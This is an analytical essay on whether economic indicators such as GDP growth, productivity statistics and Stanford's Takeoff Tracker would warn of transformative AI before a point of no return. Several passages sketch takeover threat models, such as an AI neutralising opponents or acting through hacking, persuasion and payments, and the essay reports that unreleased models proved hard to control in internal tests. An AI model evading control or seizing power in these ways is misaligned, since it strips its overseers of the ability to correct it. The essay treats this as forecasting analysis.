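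The test is hard to pass if explosive growth comes soon. Suppose world output first doubles in a single year in 2030. To pass the test, output must also have doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grew by 3 percent in 2026, it would have to grow by 25 percent in each of the next three years.

AI could be growing very fast without much effect on these figures. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, and AI's share of that is $100 billion and triples every year. AI would add 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. An economist might dismiss the first two numbers as noise and would then have about two years before the change was obvious to everyone. A participant in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, however, could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars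 of value well before it became superintelligent, meaning much better than humans at almost everything. Those trillions would be a visible warning if they came early enough.

Kokotajlo's deeper objection is that the test doesn't measure when the point of no return comes. In one of the essay's scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. At that price it can't replace many workers, so growth rises gradually and the transition passes the test. But the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents early. In another, people see plenty of warning signs and worry a great deal about AI, but deployment takes so long that growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without pausing at 30. That transition fails the test despite the ample warning.

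### Developers as their own first customers

The makers of steam engines, electrical equipment and computers had to wait for others to buy the technology and reorganise around it. An electrical manufacturer could install motors in its own works, but those motors did not design better ones. AI developers, by contrast, can use a new system for AI research as soon as it finishes training, without selling it to anyone, and the result is a better system.

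The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes a world in which governments keep AI from changing housing or medicine, so very strong tools exist but GDP barely moves. Regulation of those industries would not stop AI companies from using AI to write their own training code, since rules such as those protecting hospital patients don't apply to that work.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, notes that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. A company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards have run hundreds of thousands of copies on them, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Once AI could do every task in AI research, a company could therefore have the equivalent of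 millions of excellent researchers.

The earliest transformative AI systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would soon raise that number.

### When does progress sustain itself?

More researchers make faster progress, but good ideas get harder to find. Forethought's central question is which effect is stronger if computing power stays fixed and only software improves. Let *n* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Progress keeps speeding up if *n* is more than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

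The reason is a race between two quantities. For software to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*n*), so each doubling takes that many times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. So:

*time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/n) ÷ 2*

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. In one version, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes one and a half times as many. Carried on to a fourth doubling, the example runs as follows:

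| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions. When the number of papers triples, *n* is about 0.6 and the four doublings take sixteen months, each longer than the last. When the number rises by half, *n* is about 1.7 and the doublings take five and a half months, each shorter than the last. If the second sequence continued without limit, it would reach infinity after eight months. Real progress would hit physical limits first, and *n* would have to fall as progress approached them, but nobody knows how far above human level those limits are.

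Progress can be fast on either side of the threshold. If the first doubling takes a month and *n* is 0.7, software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. If *n* is 3, the same improvement takes about ten weeks. For comparison, Forethought estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months.

To estimate *n*, Epoch AI compared the growth of efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers:

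| Field | Central estimate of *n* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to current AI, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Efficiency figures leave out new abilities and gains from better ways of using a finished model. Allowing for those, Forethought put *n* at roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because the past gains came while researchers had more and more computing power, whereas the calculation assumes a fixed amount.

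That final range includes the threshold, so the evidence supports taking self-sustaining acceleration seriously but doesn't show that it would happen. The inputs are also rough. A count of researchers ignores how good they are, and most of the data cover the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one.

### What could hold it back

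Forethought takes the shortage of computing power for experiments most seriously. Researchers learn what works by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting to use it. The low end of the estimate for *n* reflects this. Past researchers may also have found easy improvements each time they reached a new scale of computing, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not reach new scales.

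Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. It adds that AI researchers could check experiments for mistakes beforehand and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These replies make it plausible that research could stay fast, but they don't show that *n* would stay above 1.

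Long training runs cause a similar delay. If every new generation needs months of training, progress can't double every week. However, developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. With a thirtyfold gain, they could cut training time to a third and still train a system with ten times as much effective computation. Forethought concludes that training time would probably postpone an acceleration rather than prevent it.

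AI may be unable to do some research tasks. If it did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, research would go ten times faster at most. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, but the feedback loop can't run away until AI can do nearly everything, including choosing what to investigate.

Researchers disagree about how soon that will be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Even a forecaster with a distant median date can therefore see a substantial risk of very little warning.

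Patel, a podcaster, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also recalls arguing for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. The two views are consistent if research could supply the missing abilities.

The need to act in the physical world is a much stronger reason to doubt sudden economic growth than to doubt the early arrival of transformative AI. In the growth model of the *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited thinking by AI raises GDP only about fourfold if the stock of machines and the level of technology stay the same. GDP could therefore lag far behind AI capability, which makes it less useful as a warning.

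The objection partly holds for irreversible harm. Someone would have to grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and an AI trying to take over would need people or robots to act for it. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Hacking, persuasion and payments all work through existing networks. It is uncertain how much an AI could achieve with these alone, but it would not have to wait for new factories, as economic growth would.

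Narayanan and Kapoor think that the limits outside AI would remain even if AI improved itself. Their argument is convincing for construction, medicine and most of the economy, but weaker for AI research, where the company owns the computers, sets the rules and can test many results automatically. They concede that self-improvement would make their view more likely to be wrong, so their case for long warning depends partly on AI not improving itself, which other forecasters now expect it to do within about a year.

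### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

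METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra infers from this estimate that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues' full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, and the slowest of their simple extrapolations gives mid-2028. These dates are close together, but several of their methods rely on recent data from the same company and could be wrong for the same reason.

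The group's forecasts have erred in both directions within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their 2025 scenario, and a July update raised this to about 75 percent. Their model as of August instead underestimated progress. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November. They say they do not yet know why the model failed.

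Christiano's recent statements are more striking, since Christiano proposed the GDP test and had long expected economic growth to provide warning. In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's short-term worry that AI development is itself becoming automated. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if superintelligence did arrive within that year, it would come before the growth that Christiano's test requires.

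### Models that the public cannot use

Adoption surveys and productivity figures can only reflect systems that people outside the AI companies can use, and Axios reported that the best systems are not among them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely.

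Most of these sources are anonymous, and the article does not say how many months separate the internal models from the public ones. There is firmer evidence that the gap exists, because an unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that the internal models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field.

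Employees are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. In a similar scenario in Kokotajlo's 2020 essay, rival powers hoard their best AI, and world output fails to accelerate because the technology is not for sale. Here the motive would be safety, but the effect on GDP would be the same, because the models could keep speeding up research inside the company without reaching customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would also widen the gap between its internal and released models unless it slowed training as well.

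### Two timelines

Two invented timelines show how much warning time depends on the route to transformative AI. Both begin with the world economy growing by 3 percent a year. People accept that growth has changed only after statisticians publish two consecutive years above 5 percent, a rate Davidson also uses as a sign of something unusual. Governments need three years to set up safeguards, as in the first section's example.

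In the first timeline, AI takes over research inside one company, which keeps its best models to itself. In the second, AI research never becomes self-sustaining, and AI gains influence as firms and governments hand it more and more of their work.

| | Research inside a company | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | AI does most of the company's research | Firms use AI for a few tasks |
| Year 1 | AI replaces the company's researchers | Some offices reorganise around AI |
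| Point of no return | Year 2: the company loses control of a superintelligent system | Year 18: institutions can no longer work without AI systems that they do not control |
| First two years of growth above 5 percent | Years 5 and 6, as new robots and factories start work | Years 8 and 9, as reorganised firms become more productive |
| Figures published | Year 7 | Year 10 |
| Warning time from GDP | −5 years | 8 years |
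| Useful warning time | −8 years | 5 years |

GDP works well as a signal in the second timeline because AI can gain the influence that makes it dangerous only by spreading, and output rises as it spreads. In the first timeline, the danger comes from a handful of systems in one company, and the growth comes later from construction.

Christiano's test would not distinguish the two timelines. It counts a transition as slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Suppose that in the first timeline output grows by 15, 18, 21 and 24 percent in years 7 to 10, which doubles it, and that it first doubles within a single year in year 14. The transition would count as slow even though the point of no return came in year 2.

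If rules and old habits delayed every economic effect by five years, the second timeline would still give eight years of warning, but in the first timeline the figures would arrive ten years too late instead of five.

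## Do weak productivity figures show that transformative AI is far off?

AI has had only a small measurable effect on American productivity so far. If AI can take over research inside one company before it changes the wider economy, weak productivity figures don't rule out transformative AI arriving soon. They could still be evidence against it, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the figures would look like if transformative AI were near.

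### The newest figures

American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020. Single quarters are unreliable: the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the year to that quarter, slightly more than the bureau reported earlier in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so growth has only returned to normal.

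Little of the pickup seems to come from AI. Carollo and colleagues think AI has had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far, and that the pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. The economist Chad Syverson, in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group think tank (2026), dates the faster growth from mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Americans were then changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates, which fits the timing better than AI does. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing now, even if something else started the acceleration.

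Output per hour also rises when firms produce the same amount with fewer hours of work. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. New technology could cause this, but so could firms shedding staff they had kept on through a downturn.

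Economists interpret such figures very differently. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford considered AI's productivity take-off "finally visible". He pointed to a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which raises output per worker because fewer people produced the country's output. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. We cannot infer from the revision why firms hired so few people.

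Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide than labour productivity because it excludes the gains that come from giving workers more equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that TFP has grown much less than labour productivity in recent years. It interprets this as a sign that workers have better tools, partly because of investment in AI, but that broader gains in efficiency have yet to come. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a TFP measure from the same bank that also excludes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively, and which rose by only 0.2 percent over 2025.

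Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, is optimistic about AI but doesn't find a large effect yet either. In Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. By his count, productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year over that time, 0.6 points a year faster than in the previous cycle. That adds up to about 4 points of extra growth, and AI would account for roughly an eighth of it. He expects growth of about 2.5 percent a year in future, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

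In November, Furman still called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). Spending on data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction even if the centre is never used, so that 0.3 percent is not a gain from using AI.

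Some economists think AI already shows up in the productivity figures. According to the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, software and software research accounted for half of American productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. But much of that software had nothing to do with AI, and most of the period came before ChatGPT's release.

### From tasks to firms and industries

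Trials of AI on single tasks often find much larger effects. Baily and colleagues collect studies in which call-centre workers became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished tasks almost 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot. But Frey cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19 percent slower with AI. That trial is a poor guide to current models because it used the tools of early 2025, and a year later one engineer using Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days.

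Frey attributes the mixed results to the "verification tax", the time a worker spends making sure a draft is right, which offsets the time the draft saves. Checking takes little time in a call centre, where problems are standardised and supervisors can easily judge the answers. It takes much more in a law firm. In 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, filed an emergency motion with citations that AI had made up, and it was the opposing lawyers who noticed. If Frey is right, a better model raises productivity in such work only when people can trust it enough to check less.

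Gains on tasks are also smaller by the time they show up in a firm's accounts. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms, who reported that AI had raised productivity. The measured gains were smaller than the ones the executives perceived. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers attribute this gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that the extra output is still to come. The executives may also be overestimating what AI does for them.

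National productivity growth can be low even if some firms gain a lot from AI. In Feng's article, Furman describes some firms whose productivity has fallen because they hired many people to work out how to use AI. Most firms hardly use it, and perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well. If productivity rises 15 percent at firms with a tenth of national output, falls 4 percent at firms with a fifth of output, and stays the same elsewhere, total productivity rises by 1.5 − 0.8, or 0.7 percent.

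If AI were already raising productivity substantially, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) divides American industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity seems to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends have been fairly stable over time, so the difference probably has causes that predate AI. In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson finds that productivity growth has sped up more in industries that use more AI, but the correlation is weak enough to be chance. It is weak largely because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply with little use of AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky.

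Economists at the Kansas City Fed found a statistically significant link between AI adoption and productivity growth across industries, but adoption explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed. The national gain from late 2022 to mid-2025 came from industries that make up about a third of the economy, while gains and losses in the rest cancelled out.

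*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports a more positive result. In its main model, AI raises productivity in the industries that use it most, but the result weakens with a different date for when AI became widespread. The later period covers only 2022 and 2023, when about 5 percent of companies used AI, so those industries may well have outpaced the others for other reasons.

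### Uncounted investment

When a company pays its staff to redesign everyone's work around AI, statisticians usually count the hours but no output, whereas they would count an office the staff built as output. The redesign is also an investment, because it helps the company produce more in later years. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model how leaving out such investment distorts measured total factor productivity (TFP).

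A simplified version requires only growth accounting. Total output is measured output plus uncounted investment, so as long as uncounted investment is small:

*growth in measured output ≈ growth in total output − rise in uncounted investment*

The rise is in percent of output. Suppose that hours and machines stay constant. Total output then grows for only two reasons: true TFP rises, or firms have more uncounted capital, which is the stock of past reorganisation they can now use. Statisticians see no growth in inputs, so they attribute all growth in measured output to TFP:

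*measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − rise in uncounted investment + contribution of uncounted capital*

At first, uncounted investment is rising and firms have little uncounted capital, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the investment levels off or falls while firms use the capital it created, so measured growth is too high.

In the following invented example, output starts at 100 and true TFP grows by about 1 percent a year. Each unit of reorganisation adds 0.2 to output in every later year.

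| Year | Uncounted investment | Uncounted capital at start of year | Total output | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 101.0 | 99.0 | −1.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 102.4 | 98.4 | −0.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 104.2 | 100.2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 106.0 | 104.0 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 107.4 | 107.4 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 108.4 | 108.4 | 0.9% |

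An economist who looked only at measured output would report a slump in year 2 and a boom in year 4, although the technology improved at the same pace throughout.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. They estimated that the true level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official one. That gap built up over a long time. Spread evenly over forty years, it would mean that the official figures understated growth by a little under 0.4 percentage points a year. Syverson adds that the understatement can last well over a decade, so even persistently slow growth doesn't show that AI is having no effect.

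The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth, however. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for five years, it would have to rise by 1 percent of output every year and reach 5 percent, which is conceivable. To hide ten points a year over the same period, it would have to reach about half of all output, and the new uncounted capital would meanwhile be raising measured growth. Explosive growth therefore couldn't stay hidden this way for long. Because a J-curve can be blamed for any disappointing figure, the explanation needs evidence that firms are spending more and more on reorganisation.

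AI is also hard for statisticians to measure for other reasons. Highfill and Samuels note that the American national accounts have no separate line for AI, and that companies often give it away or bundle it with other products. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do the same work at half the price, its revenue halves, and its output will appear to fall unless the price statistics capture the whole price reduction.

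### A small sector growing fast

National figures can also look ordinary while the AI industry grows extremely fast, because the industry is still small. If it accounts for 0.3 percent of output and triples in a year, it adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth. If the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent, total output grows by 2.6 percent. American business output also grew by 2.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would not by itself suggest a revolution.

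The actual contribution could easily be smaller. Some customers will pay for AI by spending less on ordinary software, and the new sector may draw engineers and electricity away from other industries. But the sum covers only what the AI industry produces, not what its customers gain by using AI.

### How long a change takes to stand out

Even if AI raised growth and statisticians measured it perfectly, economists would need time to distinguish the change from ordinary ups and downs. Suppose that yearly productivity growth varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An average over *n* years is more reliable than a single year, and its standard error, the typical size of its error, is 1.5 ÷ √*n*. By a common rule of thumb, a change stands out once it is twice as large as the standard error. This gives:

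*years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²*

A one-point rise takes (3 ÷ 1)², or nine, years to stand out, and a three-point rise takes one year. The 1.5 figure for the variability of growth is an assumption, so the table also shows results for less and more variable growth.

| Rise in yearly growth | Standard deviation of 1 point | 1.5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (the pickup since mid-2022) | 8 years | 18 years | 33 years |
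| 1 point | 4 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| 3 points | under 1 year | 1 year | about 2 years |
| 10 points | under 1 year | under 1 year | under 1 year |

The forecasts that economists usually debate are for relatively small gains, which take longer to confirm. BMO, a Canadian bank, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that generative AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, confirming that gain would take 900 years. Researchers at Anthropic expected AI to add 1.0 to 1.2 points a year to labour productivity growth, which would take six to nine years to confirm.

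These waits are probably too short for moderate changes, because the formula treats the old average as known exactly. If economists had to estimate it from twelve earlier years (the length of the cycle that ended in 2019), a one-point rise would take 36 years to stand out instead of nine. A three-point rise would still take only about one year. Because of chance, the observed rise is also as likely to fall short of the threshold as to exceed it in the year the formula gives. People can, however, act before the rise reaches two standard errors.

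The San Francisco Fed used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was about 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. Its economists also ran the model on data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The probabilities were rising but still far from certain. Economists in 1997 would have been even less sure, because they had only preliminary figures, while the model used revised ones.

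Highfill and Samuels count about thirteen years between Solow's remark about computers and a consensus that information technology had contributed greatly to growth. Statisticians spent part of that time improving the figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, began to treat software as investment only in 1999.

Productivity figures are therefore slow to confirm a moderate gain, but they would quickly confirm an explosive one. If growth jumped to 15 percent a year, economists would argue about the cause but not about whether the jump had happened. But the figures would show the jump only after it had begun, so they would give no advance warning.

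### What weak figures should do to a forecast

Weak figures are evidence against the early arrival of transformative AI only if they are less likely when it is near than when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of weak figures if transformative AI is near ÷ chance of weak figures if it is not)*

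How much weak productivity figures, meaning no clear rise due to AI, should lower the probability that transformative AI is near depends on how likely such figures would be if it were near. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 20 percent chance that it will arrive within five years, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and that weak figures are 95 percent likely if it will not. If weak figures are 90 percent likely when it will, the new odds are 0.25 × 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.24, and the probability falls only to 19 percent. If they are 40 percent likely when it will, the probability falls to about 10 percent.

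| Chance of weak figures if transformative AI is near | Probability after weak figures | Probability after a clear rise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 33% |
| 65% | 15% | 64% |
| 40% | 10% | 75% |

The 90 percent suits someone who expects AI to take over research inside a company first, and the 40 percent someone who expects it to gain influence through wide adoption. The middle row is for someone who thinks the two routes are equally likely and starts by giving each a 10 percent chance. After weak productivity figures, the adoption route falls to 4.5 percent, while the research route stays at 10 percent. The total falls from 20 to 14.5 percent, but more than two thirds of that is now on the research route, where productivity figures would not provide a warning.

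The last column is a check on consistency. Someone who dismisses weak productivity figures because they would be weak whether or not transformative AI was near should also give little weight to strong ones. Someone who expects a productivity boom to precede transformative AI should raise their estimate a lot if a boom occurs and lower it a lot if none does.

Repeating the calculation every quarter would exaggerate the evidence. If productivity is weak this spring because few people use AI intensively, it will probably be weak in the summer for the same reason, so the summer figure adds little new evidence. The current American figures are also not clearly weak. Productivity growth has picked up, and economists disagree about why.

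### When weakness would count against AI

If people used AI intensively for years and productivity still grew no faster, that would be real evidence against large effects. A sceptic could fairly object that the explanations above can excuse any disappointing figure, but they could not account for that result.

Current AI use is too light for productivity figures to show whether transformative AI is far off. In August 2026 American workers estimated that AI saved them 2.1 percent of their working hours. If they had turned all that time into extra output, productivity would be about 2 percent higher than without AI, a gain of less than 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. Annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it would take more than 25 years to distinguish a rise of that size from normal variation. The current figures are therefore consistent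 with the workers' estimates.

If AI use rose over ten years from 5.3 percent of working hours to half of them, and each hour of use saved as much time as it does today, output per hour would be roughly 20 percent higher by the end. That would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a rise large enough to stand out after about three years. If growth instead stayed at its old rate for the whole decade, it would be hard to believe that the time savings were real and that workers were putting them to use. Someone who had given large effects a 20 percent chance, and thought there was only a 10 percent chance of seeing such weak figures if the effects were large, should lower that 20 percent to under 3 percent.

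Convincing evidence of this kind would combine several findings:

- Workers have used AI for a large share of their hours for several years, and not just for drafting emails.
- TFP growth, adjusted for how hard firms run their staff and machines, has stayed near its old average for longer than the detection delay.
- Industries that use AI heavily have not pulled ahead of the others, and within each industry the early adopters produce no more per hour than their rivals.
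- Firms have stopped increasing their spending on training and reorganisation, and measured growth has not risen afterwards, as it should on a J-curve.

Studies of individual firms could then show how employees used the time AI saved them. If Frey is right about the verification tax, they would be spending most of it checking AI output.

A long period of weak productivity growth despite heavy use of AI would have a precedent in computers after 2005. But computers did broadly the same office work in 2015 as in 2005, whereas AI models have changed a great deal within a single year. A decade of weak figures would therefore count much more against the models people had used for most of that time than against a model released at the end.

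## Which economic and financial data would move first?

Productivity figures take years to confirm a moderate change in growth, but other economic data might move sooner. Some measure changes that have already happened, such as a fall in workers' share of income. Others, such as bond yields, depend on what investors expect. Those expectations can shift years before the economy does, though investors can be wrong.

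### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He looked for early signs of an "economic singularity", in which information technology makes growth rise very rapidly, and set the threshold at growth of 20 percent a year.

Better computers alone would not produce such growth. Nordhaus (2015), in an earlier working paper with the same title, calculated that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by about half every year since 1940, while economic growth stayed ordinary. The effect on growth depends on how easily firms can use computers in place of workers and other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent.

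Suppose computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 1.5 percent more of it relative to labour, the elasticity is 1.5, and spending on computing rises by about half a percent relative to spending on labour. As computing keeps getting cheaper, it takes up a growing share of firms' costs, and the whole economy begins to grow as fast as computing improves. If firms use only 0.5 percent more, computing's share of costs shrinks instead, and further improvements eventually hardly affect growth.

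Each of the six tests looks for a sign that the economy is on the first of these paths:

| What Nordhaus examined | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Not found |
| Capital's share of income | Rises | Found, but slow |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Not found |
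| Information technology's share of all capital | Rises | Found, but slow |
| Productivity growth that statistics miss | Rises | Not found |

The last test is indirect. If statisticians were missing large improvements in computers, the industries that use computers would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration of that kind.

Nordhaus also estimated how far away a singularity was. In his model, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take twenty years. He calls such projections primitive. They show that the trend was slow, but extending a straight line from past data cannot predict a sudden change.

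### The Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, launched the Takeoff Tracker, now called the Transformation Tracker. It follows twelve American indicators and keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of capital (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026).

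The lab dropped two others, the elasticity of substitution and the productivity growth that standard statistics miss, because they are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because nobody can be sure which way it would move. Firms might first build a lot of equipment that adds little to output, which would raise the ratio. Once machines could run most production, each machine would produce more and the ratio would fall.

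Several of the added indicators are familiar, such as output growth, interest rates and electricity generation. Two less familiar ones measure how much of a dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital and how much goes to workers, across its whole supply chain. If electronics factories could make more electronics factories without human labour anywhere in the chain, the owners' share would reach 100 percent. So far, the owners' share in electronics has been flat or slightly falling.

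To grade an indicator, the lab compares recent data with what might have happened if nothing important had changed:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how the indicator fluctuated around that trend.
2. It simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019 with similar fluctuations.
3. It compares the indicator's actual average over the latest year with the simulated averages.

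A value at or above the 95th percentile, meaning higher than at least 95 percent of the simulations, counts as strong evidence of a transformation. One between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th counts as contradictory. Everything else is neutral. The lab's update of 1 July 2026 gave these grades:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
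| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; both supply-chain measures |
| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) graded seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong as of May. The grade for the interest rate has since moved from neutral to mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation in either the May grades or the updated ones.

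Even if nothing had changed, each indicator would have a 20 percent chance of landing at or above the 80th percentile, so two or three of the twelve would probably reach it by chance. Six have reached it, but three of those measure software or computing equipment. Those three are likely to rise together and should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

### How an old trend can raise a false alarm

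Capital's share of income gets the highest grade, although the lab describes its rise as the continuation of a long-running trend. The grade is high because the lab's simulations fluctuate around the level the trend line had reached in 2010 instead of extending the trend.

Suppose capital's share rises by 0.3 percentage points every year for reasons unrelated to AI. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If 95 percent of the simulations end up less than 2.5 points above the 2010 level, the lab will grade the evidence as strong, even though AI has had no effect. If the simulations had continued the old trend, 4.8 points would fall near the middle of their results and the grade would be neutral.

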